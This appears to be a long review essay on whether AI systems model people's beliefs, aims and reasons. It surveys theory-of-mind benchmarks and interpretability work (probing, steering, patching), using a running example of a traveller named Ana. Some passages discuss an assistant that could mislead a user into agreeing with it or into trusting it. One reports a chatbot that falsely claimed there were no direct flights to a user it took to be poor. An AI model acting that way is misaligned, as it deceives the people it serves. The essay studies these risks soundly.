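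The title overstates the result. The theorem for perfect graders shows only that honesty isn't certain. It doesn't show that honesty is impossible or even unlikely, and it doesn't cover methods that favour some systems over others based on how they work inside. Friedl and colleagues also make the problem easier than it is by assuming that the system and the people asking use the same variables. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in the system's model. Ana's question raises this problem if the assistant's model has no variable for comfort.

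*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) reaches a more hopeful result under stronger assumptions. If the translation is linear, so that each human concept is a weighted sum of the system's features, then the situations people understand determine the translation, provided they are varied enough. Suppose Ana's idea of comfort is w₁ × pain relief + w₂ × sleep. She judges one night with pain relief 2 and sleep 1 as 8, and another with pain relief 1 and sleep 2 as 7. Only w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2 fit both, so the assistant can now work out her father's comfort on nights she knows nothing about. If the second night had doubled both features of the first, many pairs of weights would have fitted. But Ana's idea of comfort may not be a weighted sum, since she may think that no amount of sleep makes up for severe pain.

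### Asking Ana

An assistant could also ask Ana when a new case comes up, instead of translating everything in advance. For example, a doctor might offer a sedative that would let her father sleep but leave him too drowsy to talk, and she may never have considered whether that counts as comfortable. Her answer would help define what she wants as well as reveal it.

Asking Ana works when she can see what is at stake. In Wentworth's case of the hidden genocide, the system asks and the person answers sincerely, but the question leaves out the most important fact. To ask a good question about the sedative, the assistant has to mention that Ana's father won't be able to talk, so it must already have some idea of what she cares about. Ana may also want to think before she answers, like the person who has just lost their belief in ghosts.

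Demski suggests that people should look for a system whose estimates they themselves judge to follow the truth. His example is depression, which many psychologists think is a set of problems that reinforce one another, with no single underlying condition. A system that modelled each problem separately might have no variable called "depression", and it shouldn't respond by convincing people that they are cured. Someone could still come to trust it, as they might trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge how depressed a person is better than they could.

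On this view, Ana needs good reason to think that the assistant's estimate of her father's comfort would rise and fall with his actual comfort, even if the assistant doesn't share her picture of it. Agreement between their estimates is the wrong test, because the assistant could achieve it by misleading her. The weakness of this proposal is that she also has to judge whether the assistant deserves her trust, and an assistant that was good at seeming trustworthy could mislead her about that too.

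### Have language models already learned our concepts?

A reader who has used a modern language model may think that it has already solved much of this. Such models are trained on a great deal of text about patients, pain and sedatives. A good one can explain, without a mathematical definition of comfort, that a silent patient may still be suffering.

Some evidence suggests that people and machines form similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the possible meanings beforehand. Researchers have found what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks, and have combined parts of separately trained networks. A 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggests that modern networks largely converge on common representations.

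The match is only partial. *Asking without Telling* (2020) examined BERT and ELMo, two early language models, by training a simple classifier to sort their representations into categories that were not set in advance. Some matched categories that linguists already used, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others did not, including a division between large and small numbers. Both models are very old, but *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) shows that finding a concept inside a network is still difficult. It tested methods for separating known concepts in a model into individual features. Each feature usually responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and changing one feature often affected several concepts.

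None of these studies measured whether a machine's concept of comfort agrees with a person's in unfamiliar cases, where a difference would matter most to Ana. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* also points out that useful concepts depend on the environment a learner observes, and that language models have mostly observed text, not the physical world. This is a reason to take Armstrong's caveat about grounding seriously for the word "comfortable".

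In 2021, Christiano and colleagues raised a related concern that, as language models improve, it may become harder to tell whether they use words to express what they have worked out or to predict what a person would say. A model that predicts what a person would say could describe Ana's idea of comfort perfectly. But when she asked how her father was, it might still tell her what someone who had read the reports would believe, rather than what it had worked out.

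### Two pictures and a link

To understand what Ana wants for her father, an assistant needs to represent her picture of the world separately from its own. It also needs to link the two, so that it can tell which states of the world, as it sees them, she would count as comfortable.

Suppose the nurses tell Ana that her father is resting quietly, and she believes that he is comfortable. His heart rate and movements, however, suggest that he is in pain and too heavily sedated to complain. An assistant that had only her picture of the situation would agree with her. One that had only its own picture would record a fast pulse and a high dose of sedative without seeing why either should matter to her. With both pictures but no link between them, it could predict that the nurses' report will relieve her and that his pulse will stay high, but not that she would want to know about his pulse. With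 the link, it could work out that he is not comfortable in her sense of the word and that she would want someone to check on him.

The link doesn't have to cover everything. If Ana also lights a candle every Sunday to keep her late mother's ghost content, the assistant may find nothing in its own picture that corresponds to the ghost. But she may light the candle partly because her family always has, or because she likes doing it, and those wants don't depend on the ghost being real. The assistant can remind her to buy candles without pretending to know whether her mother's ghost is content.

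## Tests of what AI systems can do

If Ana's father has gone home from the hospital without her knowing, an assistant that tracks her beliefs separately from its own should still expect her to go to the hospital. In the early 2020s, researchers began testing language models for this ability with false-belief stories like the one about Sally's marble.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that some models did very well on false-belief tasks. The final version of his study (2024) used 40 of them. To pass a task, a model had to answer correctly about a story in which a character has a false belief, three matched stories in which the character is not mistaken, and reversed versions of all four. GPT-3.5 passed 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 passed 75%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning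 language.

Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, replied in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam thought it contained chocolate. He argued that failures like this should count for more than a high average score. *ToMBench* (2024), a set of tests, compares the problem to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's unintentional cues. GPT-3.5 may likewise have been reacting to the familiar outline of the story.

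James Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave a wider range of tests to 1,907 people and to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did badly at recognizing a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realizing it. Llama 2 seemed to beat people on faux pas, but follow-up tests suggested that it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story. GPT-4 could usually work out that the speaker didn't know, but avoided committing to that answer. So neither model's faux pas score was a good measure of how well it could infer what the speaker knew.

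### Answering and acting

Those models are old, and newer ones rarely fail simple questions about what a character knows. The main criticism today is that such questions test the wrong thing. *FANToM* (2023) lists five earlier benchmarks, or standard tests, of whether models can follow false beliefs in stories. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024), Matthew Riemer and colleagues call this ability *literal* theory of mind, which means answering correctly about someone's mental states or predicting what they will do. They think people usually care more about *functional* theory of mind, which means adapting one's behaviour to the other person. For example, an assistant would have only the literal kind if it could answer that Ana wrongly believes her father is in hospital, but still sent her a reminder about visiting hours.

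Riemer and colleagues had models play simple games with very simple partners. Some models did well at predicting their partner's moves (the literal task) but badly at responding to them (the functional task). For example, a model might correctly predict that its partner will play rock again but still not play paper. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap". Other models did well at the functional task and badly at the literal one.

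Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) think researchers disagree about the results partly because they haven't agreed on what a test should show. Some want a model to give the same answers people give, while others want it to reach those answers by the same kind of computation people use. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about much the same thing. Hu and colleagues also warn that many tests don't measure theory of mind alone. A model might fail because it loses track of a long story, or pass because it has seen a similar story before.

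*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested how far models use what they can infer. In one of its 1,147 stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps. Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, the second is whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and the third is whether paying was reasonable.

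GPT-4o mini answered 93.0% of the questions about knowledge correctly, but only 40.6% of those about behaviour and 22.3% of those about reasonableness. Guessing would give 50%, so on the reasonableness questions the model usually judged people as if they knew what the reader knows. A three-year-old who points to where the marble really is makes a similar mistake. GPT-5 scored over 95% on knowledge but at least 30% lower on behaviour. Of the 21 models, only o1-preview, which generates reasoning before it answers, got more than 80% of the behaviour questions right.

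The scores on knowledge may be less impressive than they look. The main character is unaware of the problem in every story, so a program could score 100% on the first question by always answering "no", and on the third by always answering "reasonable". Part of the gap between the questions could therefore come from a tendency to favour one answer, like Llama 2's on faux pas. The behaviour question is harder to pass this way because its two options change from story to story.

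In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) asked whether models lack the ability to use what they infer, or have it and don't apply it. They tested three fairly small models. Llama-3.1-8B got 99.4% of the knowledge questions right but 28.9% of the behaviour questions. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its behaviour score to 63.2%, and a short round of extra training on an answered question raised that to 69.7%. Much of the model's failure could therefore be corrected, at least on this test.

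But not every score improved. When the researchers showed Llama an answered example instead, its score on behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its score on reasonableness fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. The gap also depends on the test. On another benchmark, one model did 7.3 percentage points better at reasoning about how mental states change than at identifying them. With a reminder, the model also has less to work out on its own. When about to book a taxi, Ana's assistant would have to remind itself that she doesn't know about the discharge.

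### Changing what someone believes

An assistant often has to change what a person believes, for instance by telling a traveler that her flight is late. Jared Moore and colleagues tested this ability in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), using a game in which a player reveals facts to persuade a target to choose a particular option. The player first has to find out what the target already knows and wants. People did 11% better than o1-preview, but o1-preview did better than people when the researchers gave players this information. Moore and colleagues suggest that people think to ask what someone wants because they have an implicit causal model of others.

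*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) tests models without any conversation. A model receives a goal, such as making Sally believe that the marble is in the basket when it is in the box. The model can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. One solution is to put the marble in the basket while Sally watches, send her out, and then move it to the box. Harder goals involve beliefs about beliefs, or several beliefs at once. Six models and 40 people attempted 600 tasks, with each person doing 15.

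The researchers also wrote a question-and-answer version of each task for the models, in which a story had already created the beliefs. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The table gives results for the four stronger models on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Passed by answering questions | Passed by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
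| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |

The best model at answering was the worst of the four at acting, which supports Riemer and colleagues. But when it had to act, GPT-5 succeeded on 74 of the 102 tasks where it had answered a question wrongly. Slater and colleagues can't explain this, but suggest that tasks that call for action may suit models better because companies increasingly train them to act. People did worse than GPT-5 and about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, though their results varied less than GPT-5's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding.

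These tasks are much simpler than real life. The characters go wherever the model sends them, and the model has no reason to want them to believe anything. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that their results provide no evidence about how models would handle desires or intentions.

### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., July 2026) presents a test in which two copies of a model must choose the same word without communicating. Each copy plays a person with a different job. If one is a tailor and the other a surgeon, they might choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". To succeed, they need a *Schelling point*, an option that each player expects the other to choose.

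The best choice depends on what each player knows about the other's job. If both players know both jobs, they should choose "stitches", which fits both. If the tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, they should choose "scalpel". If neither knows the other's job, the researchers expect "bicycle", because it has nothing to do with either job.

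Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's job. Most other models did so in only 20–30% of games when just one player knew. When neither knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless instructed to consider what the other player knew. Players often chose the word that suited their own job, as if the other player also knew that job. In some games, both players described each other's knowledge correctly but still failed to agree on a word.

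The study is a pilot with ten scenarios, no human players and no games between different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage. When neither player knows the other's job, a player could reasonably choose "stitches" instead of "bicycle", because "stitches" is the only word connected to two of the others. Until people have played the game, we can't tell how many of these failures come from not understanding another mind.

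### Playing against an opponent

If an opponent adapts, a player has to keep revising its view of that opponent. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) compared models with people in two games of this kind. Mentalization here means inferring others' beliefs and intentions and using them to make decisions. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that learned from the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices would affect the employee's expectations. The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths.

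The study compared 251 people with 2,099 "agents", which were repeated runs of a few models. In the inspection game, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In rock-paper-scissors it earned more than people did, and it did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. The comparison favoured the models because they could see the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember them and had three or four seconds to choose.

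The researchers asked three models to predict the employer's choice before making their own, and all three got better results. But only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. DeepSeek changed its choice in only 0.4% of rounds without the extra instruction and in 39% with it, so it may have earned more just because it stopped repeating the same choice.

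Sohail and colleagues also looked for the strategy that best explained each group's choices. In the inspection game, the same strategy best explained the choices of both people and GPT-5: players consider how their own moves affect what the opponent expects. Simulations of this strategy reproduced people's behaviour well but only partly matched GPT-5's, since the simulated players changed their choice in 43% of rounds and GPT-5 did so in 53%.

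In *Beyond Successful Play* (October 2026), Xie, Zhao and Wilson addressed this problem with a version of hide-and-seek that has two places. The seeker wins a round by choosing the same place as the hider, and the hider wins by choosing the other one. The researchers used opponents whose beliefs they could read exactly, so they could check whether a model won, whether it predicted the opponent's next move, and whether it knew what the opponent expected.

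Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on good moves improved its play. In one version, its average result as seeker against a familiar type of opponent rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match. But when the researchers asked a similarly trained model what its opponent expected, its answers were less accurate than answering 50% every time.

GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, was also less accurate than always guessing 50% when it had to infer the opponent's beliefs from past rounds. When Xie and colleagues gave it the correct beliefs, it chose the best move in 52 of 54 decisions, up from 36. The test was small, and knowing the beliefs made the best move easy to find. If the hider expects the seeker to look in the first place, the hider will probably go to the second, so the seeker should look there.

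These results seem to conflict with SimpleToM, where models could infer what Mary knew but didn't use it. This may be because the researchers gave the models different amounts of help. One sentence is enough to infer what Mary knows, while an opponent's beliefs have to be inferred from a long and noisy series of moves. GPT-5.4 was also given the opponent's beliefs when it chose, much as Llama was given a reminder. In both studies, models did better when they were told the relevant mental state. Ana's assistant would probably make good use of her promise if she mentioned it, but these results give less reason to think that it would infer the promise from her bookings.

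### Many tests of belief, few of reasons

Moore and colleagues' game, MindGames, is the only one of these tests in which a system has to find out what someone wants. In the others, the system can assume what people want, since nobody wants mouldy crisps and an opponent in hide-and-seek wants to win.

According to *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* (Winter and Lakhany, 2026), a common classification of theory-of-mind abilities covers beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, perceptions and non-literal speech. Most tests of these abilities in language models concentrate on beliefs. The classification includes recognizing that someone else has a different desire, but not predicting their preferences in new cases.

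*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) is one exception. Of its 5,794 questions about conversations, 28.3% concern intentions, 26.4% desires and 19.6% beliefs, and the rest concern emotions and knowledge. In one conversation, Alex tries to book a restaurant table for the same day and learns that the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice. The questions ask what Alex thinks now, what he thought before, and when he changed his mind. Six models, all small or fairly old, got between 35.7% and 63.3% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. They were much better at identifying what someone currently believed than what the person had believed earlier.

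Remembering earlier mental states matters in Ana's case because she made her promise earlier in the week. But the questions cover only what a character wants or intends, not why. A language model wrote the conversations, including the private thoughts that supply the correct answers, so the test measures agreement with a script rather than with a real person.

Winter and Lakhany came closer to testing whether a model understands reasons. They used a party game in which a player fills in the blank on a card with the answer they think a judge will find funniest. GPT-4o was the judge, and Claude Opus 4.5 had to predict its choices. The researchers kept only rounds in which the two models consistently preferred opposite answers, so Claude would fail if it followed its own taste.

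| What Claude received | Correct predictions on 147 new rounds |
|---|---|
| A request to choose the funnier answer | 0.7% |
| An instruction to choose what the judge would prefer | 19.0% |
| The same, with the judge named as GPT-4o | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o's choices in earlier rounds | 72.8% |
| Those choices with GPT-4o's explanations | 82.3% |

The explanations added 14 correct predictions to the 107 that Claude made from the choices alone. This suggests that stated reasons carry useful information, even if they are partly invented, as the shoppers' reasons for choosing stockings were. But Claude could have scored 100% without learning anything about what GPT-4o finds funny. In every round, including the examples, GPT-4o preferred the answer that Claude liked less, so Claude only needed to notice the pattern and predict against its own preference.

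### Predicting particular people

Some tests measure how well AI systems predict particular people's answers. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer about 81% of the time. The model matched their original answers about 69% of the time, or 85% as often as they matched themselves. With only demographic details instead of the interview, the 85% figure fell to about 71%.

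The comparison with people's own consistency is sensible, since no system should have to predict Ana's answers more reliably than she would repeat them. The interviews also contain much of what makes up a person's reasons, such as family, work and past decisions. But the scores don't show whether the model used them as reasons. Somebody who describes going to church every week will probably answer a survey in certain ways, and a model can predict those answers without working out what church means to them. The test also didn't cover what a person would do if an important circumstance changed.

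Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1, on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialized psychological models in nearly every experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, which a table of past choices could not do.

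Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a model of the human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall as many as 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give the same answer every time. A person would have followed the order, but Centaur kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in sequences of choices that didn't depend on what participants were trying to do.

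Supporters of Binz and colleagues can reply that Centaur does what it was built for, and that nobody trained it to recall digits like a person or to follow strange orders. Prediction is enough for some purposes. For example, an airline deciding how many seats to sell doesn't need to know why Ana flies direct.

An assistant acting for her does need to know, and an overall accuracy score may not show whether it does. Suppose that 95 of Ana's next 100 bookings are routine and that something important has changed before the other five. A program that gets every routine booking right and every changed one wrong scores 95%. Another program scores 90% by getting 85 of the routine bookings and all five changed ones right. The first program scores higher but, like TABLE, would send Ana to Lisbon after her father had moved to Porto. Accurate prediction is therefore good evidence of understanding only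 when the test includes enough cases in which a person's reasons affect the right answer.

### A test for understanding reasons

A test could consist mainly of such cases. It would need pairs of people like the promise-keeper and the anxious flyer, who make the same choices for different reasons.

1. Several hundred people choose between pairs of real trips, knowing that they may receive one of the trips they choose.
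2. An interviewer asks each person about their life, their plans and their past journeys, but not about the reasons for these choices. Another interviewer asks for the reasons separately, and the system doesn't see the answers.
3. The researchers pair people who made the same choices but gave different reasons. They match them on age, income and similar details, so that a system can't succeed by relying on stereotypes. A few extra choices, also hidden from the system, check that the stated reasons affect what each person does.
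4. The system receives the pair's shared choices and one person's first interview, and predicts what that person will choose from new options. The two people's reasons favour different choices in half of the cases and the same choice in the other half.
5. The researchers compare the predictions with what each person chooses. A week later, they explain how each option would have turned out and ask which one the person would have wanted an assistant to book. The system has to predict this answer too.

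The overnight train could be one new option for the two Anas. A few cases should also change the circumstances behind an earlier choice, as the father's discharge does.

A system that sees only the choices has the same information about both people in a pair, so it has to make the same prediction for both. When they choose differently between two new options, it will be right about one and wrong about the other. Its baseline on these cases is therefore 50%, however good it is at finding patterns in choices. If it scores 80% after reading the interviews, the improvement must come from something in them.

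Another version of the test would give the system each person's stated reason. If it then scored 95%, compared with 80% from the interviews alone, the difference would show how much accuracy it loses when it has to infer the reason. Strangers and close friends should take the test as well. If strangers scored 60% from the same interviews and friends scored 85%, a system that scored 80% would be much more accurate than a stranger and nearly as accurate as a friend.

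The two scores in the last step may differ. The anxious flyer might take the train but later say she would have preferred an assistant to book the flight and help her face it. A system that predicts only that she will take the train understands what drives her choice, but not which choice she would endorse on reflection. Asking a week later gives people time to reconsider, though some will still defend whatever they chose.

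The test would include only people whose stated reason is found to affect their choices. That would leave out the many people who have several reasons at once or don't know their own, and they may be the hardest to understand. The test would also cover only travel, so a system could do well on it and still fail to understand why someone is putting off a conversation with their brother.

None of the studies discussed here does all of this, although someone may have run a similar test. Wojtowicz and colleagues used reasons to help predict real people's choices, but the new choices were the same kind as the old ones. Winter and Lakhany compared predictions with and without explanations, but both the judge and the player were language models. MindGames makes players find out what someone wants, but doesn't compare people who want the same thing for different reasons.

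## Evidence from inside AI systems

A system that passed the test proposed above would predict choices that depend on people's reasons, but its score wouldn't show how it did so. Xie and colleagues say that neither a model's winnings nor its predictions in their game show which method it uses. The method matters on a model-based account of understanding and for the working standard, which requires representations that track a person's states and help to produce the answers. Companies keep the internals of their strongest models private, but anyone can download an open model and read or change every number in it.

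### Reading activations and changing them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It recalculates these numbers, called *activations*, at every layer of the network.

Suppose researchers want to know whether an assistant represents that a traveller has a deadline. They collect conversations with and without a deadline, record the activations at the end of each one, and train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds apart. A linear probe calculates

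s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

P(deadline) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are activations, and training sets the weights w₁, w₂ and so on and the constant b. With two activations of 3 and 1, weights of 1 and −2, and b = 0, s is 1 and the probability of a deadline is 0.73. Real probes do the same with hundreds or thousands of activations.

If the probe works on conversations it has not seen, the activations contain something that separates the two kinds of conversation. That may be only the word "hospital", if most of the travellers with deadlines mentioned one. Researchers can check this by testing the probe on wordings that were not in its training set, and by seeing how well another classifier does with the words alone. They can also shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, because a probe with thousands of weights can find patterns in noise.

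Passing these checks doesn't show that the model uses the information. According to *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), probing can reveal information without establishing its role in what a model writes. A model computes many things about a text that might help predict what comes next, but a particular reply may depend on very few of them. If Ana mentions her promise, a probe might find it in her assistant's activations even though the assistant ranks her flights by price alone.

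Researchers test whether the model uses this information by changing the activations and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. *Steering* means pushing the activations in the direction that the probe associates with the property. Adding the example's weights to its activations gives 4 and −1, which raises s to 6 and the probability to 0.998. If the assistant then puts early arrivals first, and a push of the same size in a random direction has no such effect, the probe's direction can influence the assistant's ranking. *Patching* means running the model on two versions of a text and copying some activations from one run into the other.

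If steering fails to change a model's behaviour, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use its information about a property, because the direction in its activations that best detects the property is often not the one that best changes behaviour.

### Who believes what

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, applied these methods to Mistral-7B, a small and now very old model. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers paired each version with a statement about what the pitcher contains, and trained probes to detect whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it. Whether she believed it depends on both the kind of milk in the statement and whether she saw the swap, so a probe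 had to combine the two.

They trained separate probes on each *attention head*, a component that moves information between tokens. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most probes were no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but some in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

The researchers then steered the best heads towards "the character believes this, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while steering in a random direction left it at 33%. Its accuracy on questions about characters who weren't mistaken fell from 95% to 85%. DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but it got both versions of a story right 38% of the time, compared with 37% before steering and 40% with a random direction. Steering seems mainly to have made DeepSeek more likely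 to answer that a character was mistaken, whether or not she was.

Later work broadly supports the probing results. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar information about beliefs in a model that takes video as input. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports evidence that representations of beliefs are more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. But these findings don't explain how a model works out who believes what.

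Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process step by step in Llama-3-70B. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model gets to "coffee" as follows:

1. In layers 20–34, it marks each character and object by order of appearance. Bob and the bottle are first, and Carla and the cup are second.
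2. In layers 33–38, it copies these marks to the drinks. The activations for "coffee" now contain "second character, second object" along with coffee's own mark, "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their marks to the last token before the answer. It looks back for a drink with matching marks and retrieves "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, it looks back again and retrieves the word "coffee".

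Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a *lookback*. The model keeps a reference to a piece of information and retrieves the information itself only when needed.

Their best evidence comes from patching. They wrote a second story that reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, so that the right answer was the first drink, tea. When they copied the last token's activations from layers after 56 into the original run, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied them from layers 34–52, it answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so the model would give this answer if those layers encoded only the position of the right drink and not the drink itself. This result would be hard to explain if the model had only been matching familiar phrases.

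So far the model has only tracked who did what, and someone could answer the question about Carla without considering what she believes. Her beliefs and Bob's start to matter when the story specifies who can see whom. The correct answer about Bob's belief is "coffee" if he can see Carla and "unknown" if he can't. In layers 10–23, the model creates a mark for the sentence about what Bob can see, and it looks back to that mark between layers 24 and 31. Patching in activations from a story where he can see her changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. The researchers can't yet tell exactly what the model retrieves at this step.

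Ana's assistant would need something similar to keep the hospital's message about the discharge separate from what she believes, but its task would be harder. In Prakash and colleagues' stories, two characters each do one thing, and the text states outright who can see whom. The researchers also analysed only stories about which the model answered correctly. However, they report that the mechanism generalizes to BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story.

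### A chatbot's picture of its user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a chatbot's representation of the person talking to it, rather than of characters such as Noor, Bob and Carla. They used LLaMa2Chat-13B, another old model, and had language models write thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The best probes identified these traits correctly 94–98% of the time in conversations held back from training. When the researchers used a second set of probes to steer the chatbot, its replies changed as expected for 93–100% of the questions, as judged by GPT-4.

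The researchers then built a dashboard that showed users how the chatbot represented them and let them override that representation. Among 19 participants, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns of conversation. Across all turns, it was right more often about men (70.4%) than about women (58.6%). The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot represented him as a woman. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

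In an example close to Ana's case, the researchers asked the chatbot about travel to Hawaii, and it suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights. If Ana's assistant represented her as poor because she asked for the cheapest flight, it might tell her that there are no direct flights to Lisbon, and she would break her promise. The four traits affect what the chatbot offers people, but none of them is something a person is trying to do.

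### What someone wants, and why

There is much less research on how models represent goals and motives. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, claims to know of no earlier study that treated a user's goal as a feature that researchers can read with a linear probe and change by steering. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher.

In Kwon's examples, someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The two versions of the message end with the same two sentences and differ only in the sentence before them. In six fairly small models, a probe identified what the person wanted every time, even with unfamiliar wordings, while a classifier given only the words did no better than chance. When the context only implied what the person wanted, for example because the object was a birthday present or was going in a portfolio, the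 probes were right 87–95% of the time, compared with 65% from the words alone.

As in SimpleToM, the models did not always act on what they had inferred about a person. When someone wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B respected that only 65% of the time and otherwise offered feedback. Steering raised the figure to 98% and an explicit instruction raised it to 93%, but a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%. Two of the other five models had the same problem, while the remaining three respected the wish 82–93% of the time without steering or added instructions.

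*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) comes closer to studying reasons. In its main scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided, and might report him. The doctor might act from duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm the colleague, just as Ana might book a direct flight because of a promise or a fear. Wu and Shi trained probes in Gemma 4 12B on 70 everyday events, each written with four different motives, and compared the probes' readings with the model's own ratings. The table shows the results for a doctor who goes to the authorities. On its scale, 1 is the level for texts that state the motive, and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite.

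| Motive | Reading from activations | Model's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm the colleague | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma's ratings of the good motives were higher than the probes' readings, but the two measures didn't reliably differ for the bad ones. When a doctor reported the colleague, Gemma rated the doctor's self-interest about one point lower on a six-point scale than human participants did. Wu and Shi conclude that the model represents little malice internally and attributes more virtue in its answers than it represents.

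Some of Wu and Shi's checks support the probes. Adding a sentence that gave the doctor a grudge raised the probe's reading for a wish to harm by 0.24 and the model's rating by 0.20. But when they made the doctor and the colleague rivals for a position, the rating for self-interest rose by 0.50 and the reading by only 0.03, with wide uncertainty. The probe may therefore have missed something that affected the model's answer, and perhaps some of the duty and concern for others too. Wu and Shi acknowledge that their probes may not capture everything the model represents about motives.

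Probes can find only what researchers think to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced another tool, the *Jacobian lens*. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the lens measures how a model's activations affect its later outputs on average, to identify concepts the model is poised to put into words. The lens might reveal whether "promise" or "father" was active while an assistant ranked Ana's flights. Researchers would still have to show that the assistant connected the promise with Ana and with her choice.

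### Four conditions for representing an aim

Suppose researchers claim to have found a representation of Ana's aim of being with her father on Saturday morning. To support the claim that the assistant understands this aim, the representation would have to meet four conditions:

1. **It is about Ana, and separate from the system's own aims.** If an airline instructs the assistant to sell overnight flights, its representation of what Ana wants should stay the same.
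2. **It keeps her beliefs, desires and reasons apart.** If she hears that her father has gone home, the assistant should change what it represents her as believing and her reason for going to the ward, but not her desire to see him.
3. **It carries over to new situations.** A probe trained on conversations about flights should still work if she considers a train or the hospital moves her father to Porto.
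4. **It drives behaviour.** If researchers change the representation so that only price matters to her, the assistant should recommend the overnight flight, while its answers on other subjects stay the same.

| Study | About the person, and separate | Belief, desire and reason apart | New situations | Drives behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Partly: separates a character's belief from the facts | No: beliefs only | Partly: other questions about similar stories | Partly: clearer in Mistral than in DeepSeek |
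| Prakash and colleagues | Partly: separates two characters | No: beliefs only | Partly: a second set of stories | Yes, in simple stories |
| Chen, Wu and colleagues | Partly: about the user | No: demographic traits only | Partly: from invented to real users | Yes |
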